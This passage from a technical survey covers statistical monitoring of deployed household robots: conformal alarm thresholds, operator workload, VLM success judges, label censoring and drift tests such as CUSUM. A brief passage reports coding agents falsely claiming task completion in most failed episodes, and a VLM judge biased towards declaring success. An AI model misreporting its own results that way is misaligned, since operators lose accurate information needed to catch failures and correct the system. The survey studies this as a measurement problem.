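In the VLA-TuG tests, with a 20% target, the average false-alarm rate was 19% on familiar tasks and 37% on tasks the probe had not seen. Park and colleagues are more optimistic about their own monitor because successful episodes had similar scores on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that its threshold carries over to new tasks. They may well be right about their monitor, but the VLA-TuG result shows that an operator can't assume a threshold will carry over.

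### Missed failures need their own bound

A bound on false alarms does not limit missed failures. To bound those, developers need recorded failures. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate a warning system on unsafe situations and guarantee that it misses at most a share *ε* of them. For example, developers could take 19 failed episodes and set the threshold at their lowest peak score. The next failure, if it resembles the others, has a 1/20 chance of peaking below all of them, so the monitor misses at most 5% of such failures.

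Nineteen successes are easy to collect, but a robot that fails in 2% of episodes needs about 950 episodes to produce 19 failures. With fewer failures, keeping the guarantee means accepting more false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule using only the ranking of the scores can have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (1 + *T*)*ε*, where *T* is the number of recorded failures and *ε* is the limit on misses. For ten failures and a 5% limit, that is 45%. False alarms can be rare when there is enough data and the score separates safe from unsafe situations well. In their tests on recorded driving and robotic grasping, many set-ups had under 1% false alarms, and most used only about 50 unsafe examples.

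This guarantee applies to each situation separately, so the misses may still cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters to a company with a large fleet but hardly to a driver who will face one collision at most. They found little clustering in two driving datasets. Misses seem more likely to cluster in a fleet of home robots that all receive the same update on the same night.

The limits on false alarms and on misses can also conflict. If the false-alarm limit requires a threshold of at least 0.7 and the miss limit requires one of at most 0.5, no threshold satisfies both, and the developers need a better score. VLA-TuG tests candidate thresholds and accepts only those that meet both limits with 90% confidence. An alarm counts as a detection only if it sounds no later than the failure. If no threshold passes, the method reports that it cannot support the targets.

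Such guarantees were modest in the 14 runs, each calibrated on 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the method certified none of the runs. With a 20% limit, it certified seven and could guarantee a detection rate of 35% in them, although the measured rate was 58%. On familiar tasks, all seven met both the false-alarm target and the detection target. On new tasks, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target.

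### An average can hide a bad home

A fleet can have an average false-alarm rate of 10% while some homes have a much higher rate. Suppose 20 homes use the robot equally often. If 18 of them have false alarms in 5% of successful episodes and two have them in 55%, the average is 10%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but might be wrong for every patient under 25.

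They explain that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the predictions are too vague to be useful. They then examine the weaker aim of keeping the error below *α* in every group that makes up at least a share *δ* of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to aim for an overall error of *αδ*, and they prove that no method can do much better. The proof is about prediction intervals, but the simple method also works for alarms. To keep the error below 10% in every group that makes up at least one in 20 homes, the developers would have to aim for 0.5% overall. That takes at least 199 successful episodes, and the resulting threshold may be so high that many failures never reach it.

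Groups that the developers name in advance are easier to protect. The developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each home, task or lighting condition, as long as each has enough episodes of its own. A 10% target needs at least nine successful episodes per home, so the six or so folding tasks per home in Memo's trial would be too few to set a finite threshold.

### A threshold that moves

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption that new episodes resemble old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level after every observed result. Applied to a robot's successful episodes, their rule is:

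*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) + *γ* [*α* − err(*t*)]

Here err(*t*) is 1 if successful episode *t* set off an alarm and 0 otherwise. The target *α* is fixed. The working level *α*(*t*) determines the current threshold, and a lower level means a higher threshold. The step size *γ* controls how fast the level moves. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.05, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.045 and a success without an alarm raises it by 0.005. Nine such successes cancel one false alarm, so the level stays steady only if one success in ten sets off an alarm.

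The level cannot run away. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no alarm can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, every episode sets off an alarm and the level falls. Because the level stays in this narrow range, the errors must average out. After *T* successes, the false-alarm rate differs from *α* by at most

[max(*α*(1), 1 − *α*(1)) + *γ*] / (*Tγ*)

This holds whatever changes the scores, including a new lamp, worn pads or a new policy. Starting from a level of 0.1, the difference after 1,000 successes is at most 1.9 percentage points with *γ* = 0.05. With *γ* = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit is 18 points, which is too loose to guarantee much. They chose this small step because a large one makes the level swing. In practice it did much better than its worst case. The adaptive method stayed close to its target over two-year windows on share-price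 volatility, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

The long-run rate does not limit false alarms in any one period. With *γ* = 0.05, the rule allows 180 successes without an alarm followed by 20 false alarms in a row, which is 10% overall. For a family, that could mean a robot that stops for no reason on 20 consecutive evenings. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore classes the long-run guarantee as weaker than the one for exchangeable data.

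The rule also does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that produced random scores would also settle at 10% false alarms, but it would detect only about 10% of failures. Adapting the threshold can even make detection worse. If worn gripper pads cause successful episodes to score as high as failures used to, the rule raises the threshold and the monitor misses real failures. Jadhav and colleagues, who move their threshold only after successes, state that their bound does not cover detection.

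### Why most alarms can be false

If a dishwasher robot fails once in 50 episodes, most alarms are false even if the monitor is better than the one in the earlier example, detecting 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 episodes, it catches 18 of the 20 failures and raises 98 false alarms in the 980 successes, so 18 of 116 alarms, or 16%, are real. The table shows how this share changes with the failure rate.

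| Episodes that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 episodes | False alarms per 1,000 episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |

At a 2% failure rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 1.8% and the detection rate did not drop.

This effect can be hard to see in published figures because researchers need many failures to test a monitor. VLA-TuG uses its guaranteed rates to derive a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. The bound is 71% for a 20% false-alarm target, but more than half of the simulated episodes failed. With the same guaranteed rates and a 2% failure rate, the bound would be about 3%.

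### A probe that warned three times per episode

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* shows how a monitor can be good at ranking moments by risk of failure and still produce too many warnings. The study ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of the 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The study then tested how well its probe could pick out the last 15 time steps before a failure.

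The probe's AUROC of 0.972, mentioned earlier, covers failed episodes only. A comparison score, based on how much the actions varied under small changes to the image, reached 0.496, no better than guessing. With the study's warning threshold, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images, though these were short and active for only 2.6% of the time. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores in those normal-image episodes, so it limited the share of time steps above it, not the share of episodes with a warning. A threshold on peak scores would have limited the number of episodes with warnings, but it would have reduced detection by an unknown amount.

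Some of these warnings may have been correct. The study calls the episodes clean because nobody altered the images, but OpenVLA still failed in 43 of 100 such episodes. The study also set the threshold using the same runs in which it counted the warnings, so new episodes could produce more warnings.

The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high an estimate for new episodes. The probe's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised situations from training. When the study shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. That is still better than guessing, so the probe had learned to detect more than the black rectangle used to cover the image. The failure times came from unaudited automatic rules, and the study claims only that the signal is visible in hindsight.

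### How many robots can one person supervise?

Someone has to answer the alarms. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle, and they estimate it by dividing the time a robot works alone by the time it needs from the operator. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an early study with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. One person can handle more robots if they are more autonomous. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

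An operator's average workload can be misleadingly low. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), one robot learning tasks such as handling a test tube needed 21 to 45 seconds of human help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would occupy one operator for 9% to 31% of the time, but the paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long they can wait.

To apply the same arithmetic to the dishwasher robot, suppose an episode lasts 20 minutes and each alarm takes a remote operator two minutes. The 116 alarms per 1,000 episodes then take 232 minutes, of which only 36 go to real failures. Fifty robots working at once would keep one operator busy 58% of the time. If alarms were independent, two or more robots would need help at the same moment about 11% of the time. After a bad update, however, alarms would cluster, and a robot holding a slipping glass could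 drop it while waiting for the operator.

Driverless taxis are the largest current example of this kind of work. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. The assistants' workload also depends on how often the cars ask for help. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their cars do so, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

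An operator with too little to do is also a problem. Since experiments on radar operators in the 1940s, psychologists have found that people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, notes that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and that the decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous watching.

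These findings are evidence against having a person watch video from reliable robots and step in when something looks wrong. They apply less directly to an operator who only responds to alarms, because the alarms break the monotony. But if five in six alarms are false, the operator will usually find nothing wrong, and may dismiss a real alarm too quickly.

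## How does an operator learn whether an attempt succeeded?

An operator can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates above only if each episode has an outcome label, a record of whether it succeeded or failed. The operator also needs these labels to see whether the success rate is falling, to choose episodes for retraining, and to compare homes or software versions across the fleet. The dishwasher robot's log contains images, joint angles and motor currents, but no outcome label to mark a failure such as a bowl left leaning against the spray arm.

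### Who can supply the label

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that judgements become less trustworthy as they become cheaper, earlier and more frequent. Human reviewers are expensive and relatively trustworthy, but even they cannot always tell whether an attempt succeeded. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person watched 200 clips from public robot datasets and could not decide the outcome of 65. Human review also reduces privacy when the robot works in a private home, because the reviewer sees inside it.

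Customer reports cost almost nothing but are selective. Owners will probably complain about a broken glass but not about a plate they had to straighten. Complaints are therefore better for finding serious failures than for measuring how often the robot fails.

Built-in sensors work well for detecting simple events. The distance between the gripper's fingers, for instance, shows whether they closed on something. *RUIBench* (2026) compared human labels with automatic checks based on robot states and camera measurements. The two agreed on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements, which make up most of loading a dishwasher.

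An operator cannot rely on the program that controls the robot to report whether an attempt succeeded. In the same study, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and reported completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes, respectively. Claude Code reported completion in 94.6% of all episodes, but the figures imply that it succeeded in only about 70%. A separate judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false reports.

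A VLM that watches the recording can act as this separate judge at low cost. Chen's open model, RoboJev, takes about a quarter of a second to judge an episode, and the computing costs roughly 19 US cents per 1,000 episodes. A company could afford to judge every episode its fleet runs, so the main question is how often the verdicts are right.

### FailBench

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on data their developers had not used. The test set contained 2,197 recorded attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. People staged most of the others or created them by editing recordings. Each judge received the robot's instruction and the recording and answered whether the attempt had succeeded.

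The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the detectors, where guessing would score 0.5. The average covers 13 sources because it excludes one that contains only failures.

| Detector | Type | Average | Staged handling errors | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
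| Guardian | Failure specialist | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure specialist | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure specialist | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Even the best detector misjudged roughly one attempt in four. The detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. In an image, a plate standing in its slot may also differ by only a few pixels from one resting on top of the prongs.

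All five failure specialists scored below every general model except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was built from, although two of these gaps were tiny. RoboFAC-7B shows how a weak detector can have a good published score. On attempts from its developers' own dataset, it correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. In the developers' test, 80% of the attempts were failures, so labelling attempts at the same rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, close to the published 80.6%.

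The team also read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found a bias towards declaring success. Gemma often identified the doubtful detail but chose success anyway. In one episode an apple fell before it reached the bowl, yet Gemma described it as clearly visible inside. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, so longer reasoning alone seems unlikely to fix the problem. The team read the reasoning informally and for only one model, and RoboFAC-7B has the opposite bias. But Gemini also missed many failures. On the source that contains only failures, it recognised 12 of 30 in the main test and 17 in a later run.

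Gemini did slightly better when it first picked out the region that decides the outcome and then judged only that part of the image. Its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, and the change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The detectors received no force or sound data, although four of the sources had recorded some. A home robot's force readings might settle cases that its camera images leave unclear.

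### Are newer models better?

FailBench tested closed models from 2024 and 2025, and Chen has since scored newer ones on other episodes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 92% to 93% on 268 runs of a low-cost arm, but only 74% to 79% on 459 attempts from a wider range of labs and robots. These models saw four images per attempt and might do better with more.

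RoboJev, which saw at least ten images, scored 95.2% and 78.2% on the same two sets. The general model that Chen built it from scored 79.4% on the second set, so the extra training on robot data did not help in unfamiliar labs. Newer models are very accurate in some settings, but in others they score close to FailBench's best average. A company would need human labels from its customers' kitchens to find out which case applies.

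### What judge error does to a trend

For illustration, suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both failures and successes. If 5% of the dishwasher robot's episodes fail, the judge reports a failure rate of

0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 95% = 25.7%

If the true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the reported rate rises only to 28.4%. Most of the reported failures are successes that the judge mislabeled. With perfect labels, a standard test needs about 430 episodes before the change and 430 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With this judge, it needs about 4,200 before and 4,200 after.

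The operator can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Let *q*₁ be the share of successes that the judge labels correctly and *q*₀ the share of failures that it labels correctly. Then

true failure rate = [reported failure rate − (1 − *q*₁)] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For a reported rate of 28.4%, this gives (0.284 − 0.23) / 0.54 = 10%. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade text.

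The operator has to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from human-labelled episodes, and dividing by 0.54 magnifies any error in them. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 15 percentage points around a failure rate of 5%, however many episodes the judge scores. People could get within about two points by labelling 460 random episodes without using the judge. The correction is more useful for trends, because an error in *q*₁ affects both months' estimated rates equally and cancels when the operator subtracts one from the other.

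### When the judge's own error rate drifts

The correction fails if the judge's error rates change while the operator keeps using the old ones. Suppose the robot still fails in 5% of episodes, but dimmer light makes the judge reject 26% of successes instead of 23%. The reported failure rate rises to 28.6%, and the formula converts this to an estimated failure rate of about 10%. A change in the judge's error rates can also hide a real problem. If true failures double to 10% while the judge's rejection of successes falls to 20%, the reported rate stays at 25.7%.

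*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting bias grows as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 shrinks. In a test with biology questions, the judges graded one language model's answers much more accurately than another's. Using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

Improving a robot's policy can also cause its judge to miss a larger share of failures. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated an arm placing a cube in a tray while a fixed VLM judged the final image. In some failures, called "hovers", the gripper never released the cube. As training raised success from 66.8% to 97.0%, hovers fell from 15.9% to 1.8% of attempts. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers as successes, up from 31.1%, because a larger share of them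 were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

The better policy was still an improvement, because the failures that the judge missed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. This result comes from one simple scripted controller, and part of the change came from how the team refitted it, so a VLA might behave differently. Still, an operator that measures its judge's errors before a software update cannot assume that they will stay the same afterwards.

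### Spending a small number of human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many verdicts from the judge. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimated failure rate is

human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate over all episodes − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 400 random episodes out of 10,000 and find that 9% failed. The judge marks 27.0% of those 400 as failures and 28.4% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few failures. To correct for this, the operator multiplies the 1.4-point difference by a weight *λ*, which reflects how informative the judge is, and adds the result to the 9%. For this judge, which is right 77% of the time, the best *λ* is about 0.24, so the estimate is 9% + 0.24 × 1.4% = 9.3%. At a true failure rate of 10%, this judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given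 precision by only about 13%. A judge that is right 95% of the time would reduce it by about 60%.

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled episodes differ from the rest, while the earlier correction stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates don't change. For a robot fleet, prediction-powered inference still seems safer, because the operator can label a new random sample of episodes every month but cannot keep the judge's error rates constant.

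An operator must also decide when to ask for labels. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) combines routine checks with extra ones when the data look unusual. It ranks the current anomaly score against all earlier scores and asks for labels more often when the rank is high. It also limits the gap between labels, because accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs. In tests on eight data streams, including spam, typing and faces, MLDEMON had about 20% less estimation error than a method that asked for labels only after an anomaly, when both used the same small number of labels. Ginart, Zhang and Zou also prove that the anomaly-only method can fail in the worst case, whichever anomaly detector it uses.

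The proof for MLDEMON assumes that accuracy changes gradually, but a software update can change it suddenly. The proof also assumes that experts provide labels immediately and correctly. None of the data streams used to test MLDEMON came from robots. In the worst case, halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many labels.

### Labelling only the suspicious episodes

Reviewers naturally look at episodes with alarms first, but these are not a fair sample. The monitor from the previous section raised 116 alarms in 1,000 episodes and caught 18 of 20 failures. We assume for now that its alarms do not stop the robot. If reviewers watch only the 116 episodes with alarms, they will miss the other two failures, and the monitor will appear to have a detection rate of 100%.

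Suppose the operator also watches a random tenth of the 884 episodes without an alarm, and counts each missed failure in that sample as ten. The estimate is then correct on average, at 18 + 10 × 0.2 = 20 failures. But in about four months out of five the sample contains neither of the two missed failures, so the operator has to pool results over many months or many robots. Without the weighting, the estimated failure rate would be the share of failures among the reviewed episodes, about 9%, which is more than four times the true rate of 2%.

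### What an intervention hides

If every alarm stops the robot, nobody sees how the 116 episodes with alarms would have ended. Statisticians call such outcomes censored. The operator sees 884 completed episodes with two failures. Leaving out the stopped episodes gives a failure rate of 0.2%, and counting them all as failures gives 11.8%. Without further evidence, the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

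A more cautious monitor makes this worse. If it stopped the robot in half the episodes, half the outcomes would be missing, and the operator could not tell whether the monitor was preventing failures or interrupting successes. The moving threshold described earlier would also stop working as intended, because its rule depends on knowing which alarms came in episodes that would have succeeded.

A human takeover also hides whether the attempt would have succeeded. It shows that a person expected trouble, but the person may have been wrong. Wan and colleagues describe HG-DAgger, a method from self-driving research that sets an uncertainty threshold using the moments when a driver took over, so the threshold also reflects how nervous the drivers were.

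### Recovering the hidden outcomes

A random audit lets the robot continue after a small, randomly chosen share of alarms. If the dishwasher robot ignored 5% of its alarms, the operator would see the real ending of about six alarmed episodes per 1,000. After about 17,000 episodes, the operator would have 100 such endings, enough to estimate the share of alarms that are correct to within about seven percentage points. The risk is that an ignored alarm was correct. An operator could reasonably take that risk when the robot is holding a plastic cup, but not when it is holding a knife near a child, so the audit provides no evidence about alarms in that second situation. Having a person stand by to stop the robot makes the audit safer, but the operator doesn't learn how the stopped episodes would have ended.

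In shadow running, a new monitor records its alarms without acting on them. The episodes run to their natural end, so the operator can count missed failures and false alarms. But if no other monitor is active, the robot has no protection during the trial. If the old monitor stays active, the operator still can't see how the episodes it stops would have ended. Shadow running is less useful for a new policy. The operator can record which actions the new policy would have chosen, but the robot never carries them out, so there is no outcome to label.

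Replay is an attempt to reconstruct the missing ending of a stopped episode in a simulator or a world model, a network that predicts video of the results of a robot's actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model with six policies on 90 recorded sessions each. The model received the first image and the policy's recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged the predicted video. The estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. That figure compares six averages, and a model can get averages right while getting many single episodes wrong. A stopped episode also has no recorded actions after the stop, so the policy would have to choose them from predicted images, and errors in those images could lead to wrong actions.

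The judge adds its own errors. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a VLM trained to rate generated videos gave the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, but the score they gave combines task success with video quality. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which one judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated and real video. They also warn that a world model may show a success where the real robot would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is. Replay is therefore safer for choosing which stopped episodes to recreate on a lab robot than for filling in missing labels.

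## How is gradual change noticed across many episodes?

An operator can notice gradual change by comparing many recent episodes with earlier ones. An input test checks whether recent camera images and sensor readings still resemble those from before release, while a performance test checks whether the robot now fails more often.

Input tests need no outcome labels, but they also raise alarms for harmless changes such as the red tablecloth. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the changes made the cart's movements very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed up.

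Performance tests ignore harmless changes, but they can be late to detect harmful ones. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that loosens slowly but still holds, until one day it falls out. The success rate looks fine until the day the bolt falls out.

### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test takes a batch of old episodes and a batch of new ones and measures how different they are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity function *k*, which is close to 1 for two similar images and close to 0 for very different ones:

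MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

Suppose pairs of October images have an average similarity of 0.80, pairs of December images 0.78, and mixed pairs 0.70. Then MMD² = 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.18. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near zero. To check whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the operator shuffles all the episodes into two random batches 1,000 times and recalculates MMD² each time. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give 0.18 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

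That 5% applies to a single comparison, so an operator who repeats the test every evening will get many more false alarms. Luo and colleagues see no obvious way to run such tests on a continuing stream of episodes without losing the guarantee or using the data very inefficiently.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Martingale tests let an operator check for change after every episode. The test works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each episode that something has changed. The odds are fair, so if nothing has changed, the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. If the operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, Doob's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 in 100, however often the operator checks.

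A conformal martingale is a running bet on how strange each new episode is. Each episode gets a strangeness score, such as the distance from its image to the most similar earlier one. The test then computes *p*, the share of all episodes so far that are at least as strange. If new episodes resemble old ones, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√*p*) after each episode. The fourth-strangest of 100 episodes has *p* = 0.04 and multiplies the capital by 2.5, while an ordinary one with *p* = 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. A run of strange episodes makes the capital grow quickly.

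### Picking the newer episode

Conformal martingales tend to be slow with camera images, so Luo and colleagues replaced the strangeness score with a small neural network. After each episode, their method pairs one image from it with one from an old episode that was set aside, and the network has to pick the newer image. This requires no manual labelling because the order of the episodes is already known. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, regardless of its training. A right answer multiplies the capital by 2*e*/(1 + *e*) = 1.46 and a wrong one by 2/(1 + *e*) = 0.54, which average to 1. The network then trains on the new image too, so it can learn to recognise changes that began after release.

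They call a test *ε*-sound if, when new episodes are exchangeable with the old ones, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most *ε*. With a threshold of 100, *ε* is 1%. This is much stricter than a 1% false-alarm rate per episode, which would produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 successes. Soundness does not ensure that a test detects change, since a test that never raises an alarm is also sound. No useful test can guarantee a detection time for every change, because some changes are too small to distinguish from no change.

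The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway. The training images came from mornings and afternoons, and the test images from the evening, in order. Over 100 trials, recency prediction raised the alarm after 14.45 episodes on average and never missed the change. A conformal martingale took 161.18 episodes on average and missed the change in 34 trials. With better image features, the martingale took 37.44 episodes and missed the change in one trial. In 300 trials without any change, recency prediction raised two false alarms.

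The team also tested a real robot that floats on a granite table and steers towards a docking target. After each episode they stuck another white strip across the target to imitate chipped paint. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. This was a single run, but the alarm gave an early warning that a performance test could not have given.

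The average of 14.45 is close to the fastest possible result, because the capital needs at least 13 right answers in a row to reach 100. Smaller changes could be much harder to detect, because with these multipliers the capital grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A change that lets the network pick the newer image 60% of the time might never set off an alarm.

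The change also began at the start of monitoring in both experiments, which helps the test because its capital shrinks during quiet periods. One right and one wrong answer together multiply the capital by 0.79. After 200 quiet episodes, even a network that was always right from then on would typically need about 75 episodes to raise the alarm. An operator could restart the bet from time to time, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

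### Has the robot become worse?

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) test only whether the robot does worse than its training guaranteed. Their method for training a robot arm to grasp mugs also gave an upper limit on its failure rate with similar mugs, which was 10% with 99% confidence. If the observed failure rate over *n* attempts exceeds the limit by *τ*, the chance of a result this bad under unchanged conditions is at most *e*^(−2*nτ*²), provided the limit is right. For example, if five of ten attempts fail, *τ* is 0.4 and the chance is at most about 4%.

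On a real robot arm, this test detected a switch from mugs to bowls after three grasps. When the team instead spread the mugs over wider areas, it raised an alarm only at the widest range they tried, half a metre. In simulated drone flights, two standard input-based detectors also reacted to changes that did not affect performance, while the new test did not. The new test can also return "unknown" when there is too little evidence either way, so that an operator doesn't take the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

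The result with bowls came quickly because the policy handled them so badly. If the failure rate rose only to 15%, reaching the 5% level would take about 600 episodes by the same formula. The formula also assumes a single check after a number of episodes chosen in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, remove that restriction. Their test maintains a lower confidence limit on the failure rate that stays valid however often the operator checks it. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an acceptable level, so small changes in performance do not trigger it. MAPIE, an open-source library, includes the method and notes that it needs at least some labelled data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the approach to cases with few labels,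 and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* extends it to models that keep adapting after release, as the care robot in the fairness survey would.

An average over all episodes since release responds slowly to recent changes. If the dishwasher robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 episodes and 15% of the next 100, its overall failure rate is still only 5.9%. A test for gradual change therefore has to give less weight to early episodes.

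### How long a rise in failures stays hidden

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this by never letting past successes build up as credit. The operator chooses a normal failure rate, here 5%, and a worse rate to detect, here 15%. After each episode, the running sum changes as follows:

- a failure adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10
- a success adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11
- if the sum falls below zero, it restarts at zero

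The alarm comes when the sum reaches ln 1000 = 6.91, which means that the outcomes since the last restart are 1,000 times more likely at a failure rate of 15% than at 5%. The test is also a kind of bet, in which a failure triples the capital and a success multiplies it by 0.895. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting in a similar way to test whether a model's risk has exceeded a limit. Because CUSUM restarts, it will eventually raise a false alarm, but if the failure rate stays at 5%, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 episodes.

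When the true failure rate is 15%, the sum grows by an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.07 per episode. Dividing 6.91 by the unrounded value, 0.0703, gives an average delay of about 98 episodes. This standard approximation is slightly too high here. More generally, for a rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁,

delay ≈ ln 1000 / [*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))]

| Failure rate rises from 5% to | Average delay in episodes | Time at one episode a day |
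|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 49 | 7 weeks |
| 15% | 98 | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 334 | 11 months |
| 7% | about 1,830 | 5 years |
| 6% | about 6,960 | 19 years |

When the rise is small, halving it roughly quadruples the delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related test that the expected delay also grows as the change gets smaller. Each row assumes the operator tuned the test to exactly that rise. A test tuned to 15% would rarely react to a rise to 8%, because its sum tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 9%.

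Errors in the outcome labels lengthen the delay. With the judge from the previous section, which is right 77% of the time, detecting the rise to 15% would take about 940 episodes instead of 98.

Pooling homes speeds up detection only if the change affects most of them. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 15% in 100 homes that each run the robot once a day, the pooled test detects the change in about a day. If the same increase occurs in only one of 20 homes, for example because the robot's gripper pads there are worn, the pooled failure rate rises to just 5.5%, and detection takes about 27,000 episodes, or almost four years. A separate test in the affected home would take 14 weeks. An operator therefore needs both kinds of test, even though running more tests produces more false alarms.

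### Predicting harm before it happens

All performance tests detect a change only after failures have occurred, which is dangerous if a failure means a collision. Lin and colleagues instead predict whether a vehicle is about to break a safety rule. Their monitor forecasts the vehicle's next five positions and calculates the smallest margin, which is the forecast distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for forecast error. The monitor adjusts the allowance with the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, and it trains extra forecasters on cases where earlier forecasts were badly wrong.

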